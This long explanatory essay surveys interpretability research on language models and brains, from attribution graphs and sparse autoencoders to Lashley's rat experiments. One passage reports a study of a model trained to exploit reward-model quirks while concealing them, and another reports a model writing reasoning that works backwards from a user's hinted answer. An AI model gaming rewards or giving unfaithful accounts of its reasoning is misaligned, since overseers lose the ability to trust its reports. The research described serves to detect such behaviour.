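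A log of the model's answers would not have contained the intermediate step. The graph also shows a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model uses something like a memorised shortcut alongside the two steps. The two routes add up, like the two halves of the landing-light network. The tests support the broad outline better than the details. The researchers chose the groups of features before measuring the effects, but they usually changed whole groups at once and used the range of layers where the effect was largest.

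### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published are successes, and they say even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations have since replicated and extended the method, according to Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features.

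The features don't reproduce the model accurately. Ameisen and colleagues ran their best replacement for an 18-layer research model without error terms, on test cases where the original was right but not very confident. The replacement's most likely next token matched the original's in 50% of them. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the reconstruction error was 21.7%, even with 30 million features.

On a single prompt, the error terms make up the difference exactly, but nobody can say what an error term represents. In one example, a user asked for password-stealing software in scrambled spelling, and the model refused. Nearly everything in the graph at the scrambled words was an error term, so the researchers could not trace the refusal back to its source. According to *What is the functional role of SAE errors*, a post on the forum LessWrong, error terms often carry a substantial share of the influence,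 especially when prompts are complex or unusual. These are often the prompts that a safety tester most needs explained.

Because the attention is fixed, the graph also omits why the model moved information from one token to another. Suppose a text mentions Aunt Sally, and a later sentence breaks off after "Aunt". The graph shows that the model predicts "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier, but not that the model searched for what followed the previous "Aunt". For a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traces the answer "B" to a feature for text that follows "(b)", but doesn't show how the model identified 1945, the year given there, as correct. Ameisen and colleagues write that in many cases this omission makes their graphs "essentially useless".

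A graph may also show steps that the model doesn't take. When Ameisen and colleagues studied how a model names the country that goes with Copenhagen, a transcoder trained separately on each layer gave a chain of seven steps through Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version collapsed these into the first layer, which made the chain easier to read. But the researchers also saw Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other in turn, which cross-layer graphs cannot show. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* examines the problem in a small logical network whose workings are known. The transcoder could replace a chain of several steps with a sum of single steps that gave the same output. The usual penalty for using many features encouraged this, so it can lead to a short explanation that is wrong about the steps.

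Each graph also accounts for only one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues tried to read the connections between features directly, to get an account that covers all prompts. But they found strong connections between features that never activate together, and these connections have no effect on what the model does. They also looked for a general feature for saying "during". They used twelve prompts that the model completed with that word, and no feature was active in all twelve. So the method can greatly shorten the account of one answer, but it doesn't yet give a short account of the whole model. The decomposition of weights by Bushnaq and colleagues had the same limitation.

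### Features against simpler tools

If sparse autoencoders find the concepts that a model uses, their features should be useful for practical tasks. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in 2025 by using the features to detect users with harmful intentions. They compared the features with a linear probe, a weighted sum of a model's activations. Researchers set the probe's weights using examples labelled as harmful or harmless.

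The training data was about 4,000 requests to a chat model. Some of the harmful ones included "jailbreaks", such as role-play instructions, meant to get past a model's safeguards. Some harmless ones contained a harmful request but asked only for something innocent, such as its word count. The final test used other collections of requests, with jailbreaks and innocent instructions that hadn't appeared in training.

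Detectors built on features did worse than the linear probe on the new material. The researchers had expected them to do better, because a detector that uses a handful of meaningful features should have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns in the training data. The probe scored above 0.999 on a measure of the chance of ranking a random harmful request above a random harmless one. A detector that used a single feature could not fit the training data. One that used about twenty features could fit it, but did noticeably worse than the probe on the new requests. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed about half the gap.

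The autoencoder had also lost some relevant information. A linear probe trained on the activations it rebuilt scored 0.04 to 0.05 lower on the new requests. The researchers suggest that the autoencoder may have missed the relevant concepts, or that "harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of concepts that the model has.

The features did help to expose a flaw in the data. One of the best at separating the two groups responded to question marks, and it worked because only the harmless training examples included questions. The researchers corrected the data, which presumably helped the linear probe too. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, a study by Kantamneni and colleagues, found that simple methods could also expose such flaws, and that combining autoencoders with them gave no consistent improvement. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, a position paper by Peng, Movva and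 colleagues, defends the technique. It argues that the failures concern concepts researchers already know, and that the technique's strength is finding ones nobody thought to look for. The question marks fit that description, although they were a fact about the data rather than the model.

This result counts against sparse autoencoders but not against studying a model's internals, since the linear probe also reads activations. The probe's success means that information about the user's intentions is easy to find in the activations. But a probe doesn't explain how the model uses that information, or whether it does. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, compare this with throwing block letters into a pond. Someone with the right instruments might work out the word from the ripples, even though nothing in the pond uses that information.

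Korznikov and colleagues questioned whether the features autoencoders find are real by testing them on artificial activations. They created 3,200 feature directions in a 100-dimensional space, some much more common than others, and mixed about 20 at a time. Each autoencoder's dictionary had one entry for each feature. All four designs they tested reproduced about 71% of the variation in the activations, but three recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features, and the best recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were common ones, which is worrying if, as the AI Frontiers commentary argues, rare cases are the dangerous ones.

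With real activations, nobody knows the true features, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary autoencoders with deliberately handicapped ones. In one version, each feature's direction had to stay close to a random starting point, at an angle of no more than 37 degrees. In the others, either the directions or the encoder's weights were entirely random and could not change. The best of these scores came close to those of the fully trained autoencoders:

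| Test | Fully trained | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Variation in activations reproduced | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of the features' descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept from one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without disturbing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The comparison is less damaging than it looks, because the close match on the first two tests comes from the version whose directions could move by up to 37 degrees. In a space with 2,304 dimensions, two random directions are nearly always almost at right angles, so training that moves a direction 37 degrees towards a real feature has captured a good deal about that feature. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions completely, the share of variation reproduced fell to 0.58, and the score for changing facts fell to between 0.57 and 0.62. They present their results as a criticism of the tests, which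 an autoencoder can nearly pass without finding the model's features. They didn't test cross-layer transcoders, so the results don't directly undermine the Dallas graph. But the results are a reason to require more evidence for a feature than someone's ability to describe it.

### Thirty-six plus fifty-nine

Addition is a useful test because researchers can check every feature on every problem. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and traced how it adds 36 and 59.

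The model uses several routes at once to add 36 and 59. One estimates the size of the answer. Features for adding something near 36 to something near 60 lead to a feature for a sum near 92. Another route uses only the last digits. A feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 leads to a feature for sums that end in 5. If the estimate is accurate to within about five either way, the answer must be 95, the only number in that range that ends in 5.

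To check this, the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6. The model then answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 plus 9. The pattern isn't perfect, because suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91 rather than the 92 expected from 6 plus 6.

Ameisen and colleagues report that Nikankin and colleagues had found something similar when they studied single neurons, and had called it a "bag of heuristics", meaning many narrow rules that each push the answer towards a certain range or pattern. Ameisen and colleagues prefer "graph of heuristics" because simple rules feed into more exact ones. Almost none of the features they found represents the complete answer until the last few layers.

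Some of this clumsiness is unavoidable. A feature adds up its inputs and is active if the total is above a threshold, so it can't directly detect that two numbers sum to 5. Suppose it were active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. The totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 use the same four inputs, so their combined value is the same, and at least one of them must also be above the threshold. The feature would then also be active for a sum of 4 or 6. The model therefore needs an intermediate step, which the features for particular pairs of last digits provide.

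Judged by length alone, a list of such heuristics is a poor explanation, because it may be no shorter than a table of cases. A full table of sums for two numbers from 0 to 99 has 10,000 rows and 199 possible answers, so it takes about 76,000 bits. Ameisen and colleagues count 2,931 features that are prominent in two-digit addition in their 18-layer model. At 8 bits a character, describing each feature in more than three characters would make the list longer than the table. The rule "add the two numbers" is far shorter than either.

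But the heuristics apply to cases that aren't in the table. The feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 is also active in a column of astronomical measurements, when an observation starts at minute 6 and lasts about 39 minutes. Lindsey and colleagues found it active when the model had to supply the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The volume number plus 1959, the year before the journal began, gives 1995. When they replaced the feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the model gave 1998, as their account predicts. A table of sums or the rule for addition wouldn't explain how the model dates a citation.

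With a few sentences about rough size and last digits, we can therefore predict what the model will do in new settings and after interference, so those sentences are an explanation, though an incomplete one. The full list of features is more precise but close to a table. A shorter account may also exist. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that a model keeps much of its ability to add when its representation of each number is reduced to the number's size and its remainders after division by 2, 5, 10 and 100. That fits a procedure with clocks, like the one Nanda and colleagues found in small networks. Ameisen and colleagues think their features are mostly a version of this procedure, but some, such as the one for sums that begin with 9, don't fit.

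Arithmetic also showed how unreliable feature labels can be. Ameisen and colleagues had labelled the feature for 6 and 9 from sample texts alone, as one for sums that end in 5. They could correct the label because they could check it against all 10,000 sums. Nobody has such a list for refusals, and they expect their labels to be worse there.

### Plans and goals that the outputs hid

In another example, Lindsey and colleagues asked for a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The model's second line was about hunger and ended in "rabbit". Nobody can tell from the verse alone whether the model chose "rabbit" before it began the line or found the rhyme when it got there. But the activations show that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line.

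When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model wrote a different line that led up to "habit". The same change had no effect at any other token. They also inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time. Karl Lashley had to infer that a pianist plans ahead from the speed of the notes, whereas Lindsey and colleagues could find a plan and change it. They found such features in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the model doesn't always plan or because the transcoder lacks features for some words.

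The most relevant case for safety involves a goal that other researchers planted. Companies often train chat models with a reward model, a second program that scores their answers. Marks and colleagues trained a language model on invented documents about the quirks of reward models, including a preference for poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. They then trained it to exploit some of these quirks and penalised it for mentioning them. The model then exploited other quirks that it had only read about.

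Lindsey and colleagues found a feature in this model that, in ordinary text, was active almost only where the text discussed these quirks. When they laid out 100 short questions and remarks as a conversation between a user and an assistant, the feature was active in all of them. Without that layout, it was active in only one. Most of these exchanges gave the model no opportunity to exploit a quirk, so its replies would not have shown the quirks.

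The researchers checked that the feature and several related ones mattered by suppressing them. After a request for a one-line poem, the probability that the model would begin an extra verse fell from about 48% to 12%. After a question about law schools, the share of samples in which the model added advice to call the emergency services fell from 42% to 6%, and the share with advice to vote fell from 56% to zero. The model's habit of recommending chocolate as an ingredient for soup came mainly from connections that didn't involve these features, apparently because training had rewarded that answer directly.

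This is good evidence that activations can contain information that a sample of replies lacks. It's weaker evidence that researchers could find a goal nobody knew about, since Lindsey and colleagues knew which goal Marks and colleagues had planted. The work also required a dictionary of 10 million features for one model.

### The model's own account

Language models can describe their reasoning in words, but these descriptions are not reliable enough to replace graphs. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. Schools teach this method, but it does not appear in the graph. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learns to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training data, but learns to do arithmetic by a separate process that leaves no record in words.

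Reasoning that a model writes before it answers is a better candidate for an explanation of the answer. Many newer models write long passages of such reasoning, and Keller and Eisenmann note that this improves their performance on tasks that involve logic. The model computes each new token from the ones before it, so reasoning written before the answer can help produce it, but an explanation written afterwards can't.

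The steps a model writes out can misrepresent how it reached its answer. Lindsey and colleagues gave a model a calculation that involved multiplying the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and told it that the user had got 4 by hand. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, as though it had calculated it. In the attribution graph, 0.8 came from the user's answer of 4 and the coming multiplication by 5, so the model had worked backwards from the hint. When the researchers suppressed the features for 4 and 5, the model moved away from 0.8. In a comparison problem that used the square root of 64, the model did calculate the root, 8.

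The researchers then changed the hint. In the cosine problem, the written steps changed to lead to whatever answer the user suggested, but in the square-root problem they always led to the correct result. This check uses only inputs and outputs, so a tester could have exposed the misleading steps without looking inside the model, but only if they already suspected the hint. The graph showed that the hint was the cause. It didn't show why the model relied on the hint, because the graph doesn't account for attention.

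Written reasons have another weakness even when they're honest. In *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles*, Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026) imagine a clinic that uses points to decide which patients with chest pain should see a heart specialist the same day. An abnormal heart tracing adds one point, a raised level of troponin (a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle) adds one, and being over 65 adds half a point. A clear cause other than the heart subtracts one. Patients need two points to qualify. A patient over 65 with an abnormal tracing has 1.5, so staff know that a raised troponin result would be enough.

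The clinic later adds a chatbot. A doctor asks what would happen if only the troponin result changed, and the chatbot replies that it depends on the overall picture. Its reasons sound sensible but don't commit it to any particular answer when a fact changes. James Woodward holds that an explanation should show how the outcome would have differed if the facts had been different, which these reasons don't do. The scene is invented, and a real chatbot might do better. Someone can test a real one by changing one fact at a time and comparing its decisions with its stated reasons.

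Other researchers are trying to put activations themselves into ordinary language. Barez and colleagues survey several such methods. In Patchscopes, researchers copy an activation from one run of a language model into another run of the same model, whose prompt asks it to put the activation into words. LatentQA trains a model further to answer questions about activations. These methods could take much less work than tracing arrows by hand. They also raise the same problem as the 36 plus 59 example, because a model that has learned to write plausible descriptions may write one that doesn't match the activation. Researchers therefore need to test these descriptions like any other claim about the inside, by changing the activation and checking whether the model behaves as the description predicts.

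### What researchers now aim for

Some researchers still aim to reverse engineer language models completely. Barez and colleagues call this ambitious interpretability and count it as one of six approaches in the field. The others include a pragmatic approach, which judges methods by how well they do on safety tasks, and an introspective one, in which models interpret themselves. The ambitious goal is a long way off. Anthropic acknowledged in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, a summary of its 2025 work, that developers don't understand how models do most of what they do. Keller and Eisenmann wrote in July 2026 that existing methods still fall far short of explaining all of language models' behaviour.

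The failure of their detector led Smith and colleagues to move their effort away from sparse autoencoders towards other projects, such as comparing versions of a model and studying models deliberately trained to deceive. The team, which included Neel Nanda, the lead author of the modular addition study, had hoped that sparse autoencoders would uncover the true set of concepts inside a model, and now doubts that such a set exists. They still think an approximate understanding could be enough to debug a strange failure or to tell whether a model only pretends to share its developers' aims, so they judge a method by whether it does something useful today that simpler methods can't. They expect sparse autoencoders to remain helpful for exploring failures that nobody understands.

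This is a reasonable response to the evidence, but it changes what counts as success. A linear probe that detects harmful requests almost perfectly meets the practical standard without explaining how the model works. Someone who accepts the five-step argument could accept the probe too. Barez and colleagues ask whether understanding how models work makes them safer, and say it is unclear whether current methods can deal with the failures that behavioural tests miss.

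Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) take a third position in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, starting from the premise that models and people divide up the world differently. If so, labelling a unit that responds to positive and negative reviews "sentiment" is misleading, because it suggests that the model's concept is the same as ours. They propose inventing new words for the model's concepts, as chess players did when they named forks and pins.

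Researchers have added new words to a language model's vocabulary without changing its weights. The model takes in every word as a list of numbers, and training finds the list for a new word from examples of preferred answers. One new word let the researchers control the length of answers, and another made answers more varied. A third stood for whatever the model treats as a good answer, so people could see what that was from its replies.

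Hewitt and colleagues also reply to those who want a complete map of a model. They point out that biologists have charted every connection in the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*, but the chart hasn't been enough to understand the worm. They argue that a complete account has no natural level of detail, since someone could go on from circuits to units to the atoms of the chip. In their view, an account of a model should be like a good word, which leaves out most of the detail but still tells people something. It should therefore fall between a wiring diagram and a list of outputs.

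That fairly describes the explanation of Dallas and Austin, since "Texas" there stands for a group of features whose small differences don't matter to the answer. But a new word only lets people refer to a concept, and they still have to learn what it means. They learn the word for a good answer by reading the replies it produces, which is a study of inputs and outputs. Hewitt and colleagues accept that a concept may be too far from what people already know for a name to help. They cite the grandmasters who learned from AlphaZero as a favourable case, because the researchers had chosen concepts the players could learn.

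## Does the argument hold for brains?

A researcher can read every activation in a language model and switch off any unit, but nobody can do this to a living brain. Von Neumann had the brain in mind when he suggested that the simplest description of some wiring might be the wiring itself. The best-known evidence that a brain works as an undivided whole comes from a psychologist who damaged the brains of rats about a century ago.

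### Lashley's rats

In the 1920s Karl Lashley tried to find where a rat's brain stores its memory of a maze. He trained each rat until it had run the maze ten times in a row without a mistake, retrained it to the same standard ten days later, and then destroyed part of its cortex, the outer layer of the brain. After another ten days he trained it again, for up to 150 trials, and counted its errors. If the memory lay in one spot, only the rats that had lost that spot should have forgotten the maze.

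According to W. W. Norton's *Memory and the Equipotentiality Debate*, the location of cortical damage made little difference in any of three mazes. The number of errors depended on how much cortex was missing, and the effect was greater in the harder mazes. In 1929 Lashley proposed two principles to account for this. Equipotentiality is the capacity of an intact part of the brain to take over the work of a destroyed one. Mass action is the tendency for performance to fall in proportion to the extent of the injury, wherever it is.

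Lashley concluded that learning depends on the total mass of brain tissue, not on the properties of individual cells (Liggieri 2026, *The Influence of “Background Theories”*). He also speculated that a surgeon could cut off the cortex, rotate it 180 degrees and let the severed fibres reconnect at random, with very little effect on behaviour. This thought experiment appears in *Roger Sperry, the maverick brain scientist who was haunted by psyche*, an article about Sperry, a younger colleague who disagreed with Lashley.

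A cortex like that would fit the second premise of the five-step argument, since no region would make a contribution of its own. But it would be unusually easy to summarise. Lillicrap and Kording objected to comparing the brain with a gas because swapping two nerve cells, unlike swapping two atoms, changes something. In Lashley's cortex, swapping them would make little difference, and the amount of tissue would predict how well the animal learned. This law wouldn't explain how the tissue stores the memory of a maze. Lashley never found out, and late in life he wrote that he sometimes felt "that learning just is not possible".

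Lashley's evidence for mass action was weaker than it looked. Thomas (1970), in *Mass Function and Equipotentiality*, used Lashley's records to sort the rats by the location of the damage. Five rats that had lost 10 to 11 per cent of the cortex, all of it towards the back of the brain, made significantly more errors after the operation than before, although Lashley had written that serious impairment was rare in rats missing less than 15 per cent. Of thirteen others with slightly larger injuries, the nine whose injuries included the parietal cortex, part of the same region, also got worse, while the four with little or no damage there showed no significant change.

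Four rats are too few to show that damage elsewhere is harmless. Five rats with very small injuries at the back of the brain showed no loss, so the size of an injury mattered as well as its location. The Dutch physiologist Frederik Buytendijk repeated the experiment in 1931 and questioned whether errors in a maze measure intelligence (Gruevska 2022, *Analysis and/or Interpretation in Neurophysiology?*).

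Mass action could also appear in a brain made of specialised parts. According to W. W. Norton, some of Lashley's successors pointed out that a rat in a maze uses touch, smell and hearing as well as sight. Suppose it knows one turning by a smell, a draught and a scratch on the floor, and stores each clue in a different part of its brain. A small injury removes one clue and does little harm, but a large one removes most of them, so errors rise with the size of the injury. Lashley himself, with Wiley, reported in *Studies of Cerebral Function in Learning* that some abilities instead depended on a particular area in an all-or-nothing way.

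### Specialised areas and widespread signals

Brain fMRI scans, which measure changes in blood flow, have since shown that some areas of the visual cortex respond more to faces than to other objects, and others more to places. Language seemed to divide up similarly. In 2011 Christophe Pallier and colleagues reported that some areas handle grammar and others handle meaning.

Participants in Pallier's experiment read strings of twelve words, one word at a time. Some strings were unconnected words, some were made up of short phrases, and some were complete sentences. In other strings, nonsense words replaced the main words but the grammar stayed the same, so that "higher and higher prices" became "hisker and hisker cleeces". A brain area that handles only grammar should respond more strongly as the phrases get longer, and equally strongly to real words and nonsense. An area that handles only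 meaning should respond more strongly to longer phrases only when the words are real. Pallier's team found areas of both kinds.

But the team had shown the real words and the nonsense to different people, and had used the same data to choose the areas and measure their responses. In *Distributed Sensitivity to Syntax and Semantics throughout the Language Network* (2024), Shain, Kean and colleagues looked for overlap within each person's brain in three experiments on 75 people. They found sensitivity to both grammar and meaning throughout the language areas, though to differing degrees.

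This counts against the idea that each function has its own brain area. It doesn't show that the brain has no separate mechanism for grammar, because each point in an fMRI scan averages over a great many neurons. Two groups of neurons could be side by side in the same area, or the same neurons could represent grammar and meaning with different patterns of activity, as some artificial networks do. Grammar clearly does affect how strongly these areas respond. *Linguistic inputs must be syntactically parsable to fully engage the language network* reports that they respond fully only when readers can work out a sentence's structure, if necessary by mentally reordering scrambled words.

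Recordings from single neurons show a similar mixture. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues, 2025) combines recordings that twelve laboratories made in 279 areas of the mouse brain. A pattern appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse earned a drop of water by turning a wheel to move the pattern to the centre. For long stretches the pattern was four times as likely to appear on one side as on the other, and the mice learned to use this when the pattern was too faint to see. Signals about the coming movement appeared almost everywhere in the brain and signals about the reward were also widespread, but signals about the pattern appeared in fewer areas.

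Khilkevich, Lohse and colleagues (2024), in *Brain-wide dynamics linking sensation to action during decision-making*, likewise found that mice accumulate evidence for a decision in most brain areas, but only in a small share of the neurons in each. Wang, Kurgyis and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-wide analysis reveals movement encoding structured across and within brain areas*, found that movement signals are stronger in areas closer to the motor periphery, the nerves that drive the muscles.

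A signal can be present throughout a brain or network without being used everywhere it appears. In the artificial networks that judged motion and colour, removing the direction that best predicted the motion signal hardly changed the network's accuracy. In fruit flies, stimulating a small cluster of neurons can set off courtship, aggression or egg laying. Yet *The spatial and temporal structure of neural activity across the fly brain* explains that when a fly walks, much of its brain is active, far beyond the neurons that are enough to produce the movement. Meshulam and colleagues note that experimenters have sometimes silenced areas associated with a decision without much effect on behaviour. Widespread signals therefore make the brain harder to study one area at a time, but they are weak evidence that every part matters to every output.

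### A microprocessor as a laboratory animal

In all these studies, neuroscientists may have failed to find an orderly mechanism because the brain has none or because their methods can't detect it. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried the methods on a microprocessor, whose mechanism people already knew. Kording, writing with Lillicrap, doubts that trained networks have compact explanations.

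The device was the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip used in near-identical versions in the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and an Atari games console. Enthusiasts had dissolved the casing, photographed the silicon and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect. They used this to build a simulation accurate enough to run old video games. Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the equivalent of an animal's behaviours, and recorded the state of every transistor while each game started up.

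| Method borrowed from neuroscience | What it found in the chip | What engineers know |
|---|---|---|
| Disable one transistor at a time | 1,565 made no difference, 1,560 stopped all three games, and the rest stopped one or two | No transistor is specialised for a game. They form parts such as adders |
| Relate a transistor's activity to the brightness of the latest pixel | A few transistors had strong "preferences" | The preferences do not reflect the transistors' roles |
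| Compare pairs of transistors | Weak correlations, as if they were independent | Large groups act together |
| Average the activity of a region | Rhythms much like those in brains | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Test whether one region's past predicts another's future | Some real influences, and no sign of one that exists | The missing influence is from the accumulator, which holds results, to the registers |
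| Reduce all activity to six patterns | Some followed the clock and the signal for reading or writing memory | Both signals are real, but they don't show how the chip handles instructions |

Yet the chip has a short mechanistic explanation, which computer science students learn. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out on numbers held in small stores called registers, saves the result if necessary, and fetches the next instruction. People can explain each step in terms of adders and registers, those in terms of logic gates, and the gates in terms of transistors. The parts are also strongly interdependent, since nearly half of them are needed for every game. So the failure lay with the methods, and similar failures in brains don't show that brains lack a mechanism people could describe.

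The experiment still gives pessimists some support, because Jonas and Kording had perfect data and could do anything they liked to the chip, and this wasn't enough to explain how it worked. They think the right account would be reasonably easy to test once somebody had proposed it. The chip's designers had supplied that account, but the brain has no designers to ask. Jonas and Kording allow that if the brain isn't simple, guessing and testing may never arrive at an answer.

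They also deliberately applied the methods naively. A game uses most of the chip at once, so disabling transistors was less informative than it would have been if the chip had been repeating a single piece of arithmetic. Neuroscientists have the same difficulty, because almost any task engages attention, perception and movement together. *Trading places*, an essay in the online neuroscience magazine The Transmitter, argues that neuroscientists keep using these methods largely because they have no better ones.

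### What wiring diagrams have delivered

The wiring diagram was essential for simulating the chip but gave little help in understanding it. Jonas and Kording used a program to group the transistors in part of the diagram into types by their connections. The program found several plausible types, although physically the chip has only one kind of transistor.

Biologists have had a nearly complete wiring diagram of one animal's nervous system since 1986, when John White, Eileen Southgate, Nichol Thomson and Sydney Brenner published the connections of the 302 neurons in the worm *C. elegans*. An early version had already helped to explain how the worm responds to touch. It moves backwards when touched on the head and forwards when touched on the tail. Martin Chalfie and colleagues traced the connections from the touch-sensitive cells towards the muscles, then killed particular neurons with a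 laser to see which part of the response disappeared. The result was an ordinary mechanistic explanation, which identified the parts involved and tested their roles by intervention.

Nobody has been able to derive the worm's whole behaviour from its wiring diagram. The diagram shows which neurons are connected, but not how strongly one affects another or, in some cases, whether it excites or inhibits the other. In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues stimulated the worm's neurons one at a time and recorded how the others responded. The responses differed from predictions based on the wiring, partly because some neurons release chemicals that reach others without a direct connection.

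Models of the fruit fly have done better by combining the wiring with other information. In 2024 Janne Lappalainen and colleagues built an artificial network with the connections that biologists had measured among 64 types of cell in the fly's visual system. They didn't know how strong each connection was or how quickly each cell responds, so they estimated those numbers by training the network to detect movement in video. The activity of the model's cells agreed with recordings from real flies in 26 earlier studies. To get this result, the researchers had to know what the circuit was for as well as how it was wired.

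Philip Shiu and colleagues simulated the whole fly brain without training the model, in work published the same year. They gave more than 125,000 neurons the same simple rule, to add up incoming signals and fire at a threshold, and used the measured connections between them. When they switched on the neurons that taste sugar, the simulation correctly predicted neurons that respond to sugar and are needed to start feeding. The success of such a crude rule suggests that an account of feeding can leave out most of the differences between individual neurons. But nobody can hold a simulation of 125,000 neurons in mind, and researchers still have to work out from it which few neurons matter and why.

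### Predicting neurons, choices and planets

Other researchers train large networks to predict the data directly, without first finding a mechanism. In *From Prediction to Understanding*, Serre and Pavlick (2025) discuss a prominent example, a network trained on recordings of the mouse visual cortex. It predicts how neurons will respond to new kinds of images and in new animals, and what it learned also matches some facts about the cells' types, shapes and connections. But Serre and Pavlick say this falls short of revealing how the cortex computes.

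The other model, Centaur, is a language model that researchers tuned on a large collection of psychology experiments. It reads a description of the task and a participant's earlier choices as text, and predicts the next choice. It predicts the choices of people whose data it hasn't seen better than the models psychologists wrote by hand, and it can handle variations of a task that it wasn't trained on. Its activations matched human brain scans more closely after the tuning.

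Centaur's critics, whose work Serre and Pavlick summarise, found that its predictions often differ from what people do in well-known experiments. In some cases it also predicts accurately without any information about the task, by relying on patterns in the sequence of choices. Someone who has picked the left-hand option eight times in a row will probably pick it again, whatever the question was, so a model can predict that choice without taking account of the reasons for it. Centaur's accuracy is therefore evidence that human choices are regular, but poor evidence that its steps resemble a person's.

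An experiment with simulated planets shows how wide the gap between prediction and explanation can be. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* recounts how Keyon Vafa and colleagues used Newton's laws to simulate tens of millions of orbits and trained a transformer on them. It learned to predict the planets' future positions very accurately. The researchers then trained it further to give the force acting on each planet, which Newton's law of gravitation gives in a single equation. Its answers were nonsense, and the law they implied changed with the sample of data the researchers examined. The network seemed to have learned a collection of rules of thumb that worked for the orbits it had seen.

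An essay in The Transmitter argues that a network trained on the motor cortex might predict the firing of neurons accurately and still not reveal what they compute. The usual comparison is Ptolemy's astronomy, which predicted the positions of planets well for more than a thousand years by adding circles to circles, whereas Newton's law of gravitation also covers falling apples and the tides. The essay concedes that the public may be content with drugs and treatments developed without understanding, but says that nobody could send a rocket to the moon with a model that only predicts how lights move in the sky.

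The orbit experiment also weakens the case for pessimism about explaining brains. The inner workings of Vafa's network were presumably tangled, although the planets it modelled obey one short law. So if a network that predicts activity in the visual cortex is also tangled, that is no evidence that the cortex is.

### Chirimuuta's trade-off

Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley described the nerve impulse with equations in four variables, which both predict its shape and explain it as sodium rushing into the cell and potassium leaving more slowly. In *Prediction Versus Understanding in Computationally Enhanced Neuroscience* (2020), the philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta argues that in some parts of neuroscience models can no longer do both, and traces two series of models that became more accurate but provided less understanding.

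The first series consists of programs that read movements from the motor cortex, for example so that a paralysed person can control a cursor. A method from 1986 assumes that each neuron fires most for one preferred direction, and adds up those directions, giving more weight to neurons that fire more. If a neuron that prefers "down" fires strongly and one that prefers "left" fires moderately, the cursor goes down and slightly to the left. The method also wrongly assumes that the preferred directions are spread evenly, but it remained useful for nearly three decades. A later method smooths the movement by taking into account where the cursor is probably heading. Neural networks now do better than either method, but nobody can describe in words how they turn firing into movement.

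Models of vision have followed the same course. Early models assumed a cell adds up light in some parts of its field of view and subtracts light in others. These models predicted responses to dots and bars fairly well but failed on natural scenes. Networks trained on 25 minutes of moving images can predict responses to scenes they haven't seen. Networks trained only on white noise, which looks like the snow on an untuned television, also predict responses to natural scenes fairly well.

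Chirimuuta takes her test of understanding from the philosopher Henk de Regt, who calls a theory intelligible if scientists can see roughly what follows from it without doing the exact calculation. The cursor example passes this test but a neural network doesn't, and she expects that to remain true even if researchers write out the function the network has learned. That function would have many more terms than the old models, and its output wouldn't change in proportion to its input, so nobody could look at it and see what a change in one term would do. In her view, a completely true model of the brain would be no more comprehensible than the brain itself, so understanding has to come from models that simplify and even distort.

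This is close to the third step of the five-step argument, that no description of the inside is shorter than the inside itself. But Chirimuuta's cases don't lead to the argument's conclusion. All of these models, old and new, are input-output descriptions. They relate neurons' responses to something outside the brain, such as an image or a movement, and she says that none of them describes the mechanism in between. The accurate ones are huge networks that nobody understands, and the short ones are wrong outside the laboratory, so an accurate input-output description is not short here, contrary to the argument's fourth premise. Chirimuuta also denies that the accurate ones give understanding, because scientists can use them to predict what neurons will do but not to explain why neurons compute this function and not another.

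Chirimuuta limits the trade-off to cases where a system's behaviour is far from proportional to its inputs and people need predictions outside controlled conditions. There is at least one clear exception within controlled conditions. In 2025 Li Ji-An, Marcus Benna and Marcelo Mattar trained very small networks to predict the choices of individual people and animals in six reward-learning tasks. Networks with one to four units often did better than the standard psychological models, and they matched much larger networks. With so few units, the researchers could chart how a network's state changed after each choice and reward, and identify its strategy. These tasks are simple, so the result doesn't refute her argument, but it shows that a large network's accuracy isn't always due to its size.

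Colaço, Poldrack and colleagues, in *Do DNNs explain the visual system?*, raise a different objection, that intelligibility changes over time. Scientists who work with a kind of model for years find it less mysterious, and ideas that baffled one generation have become the next generation's basic tools. Chirimuuta accepts this but answers that the old models will always be easier to understand. Colaço and colleagues also stress that a model can explain one thing and not another. A network might capture the order in which the visual system processes an image but be wrong about how the system learns.

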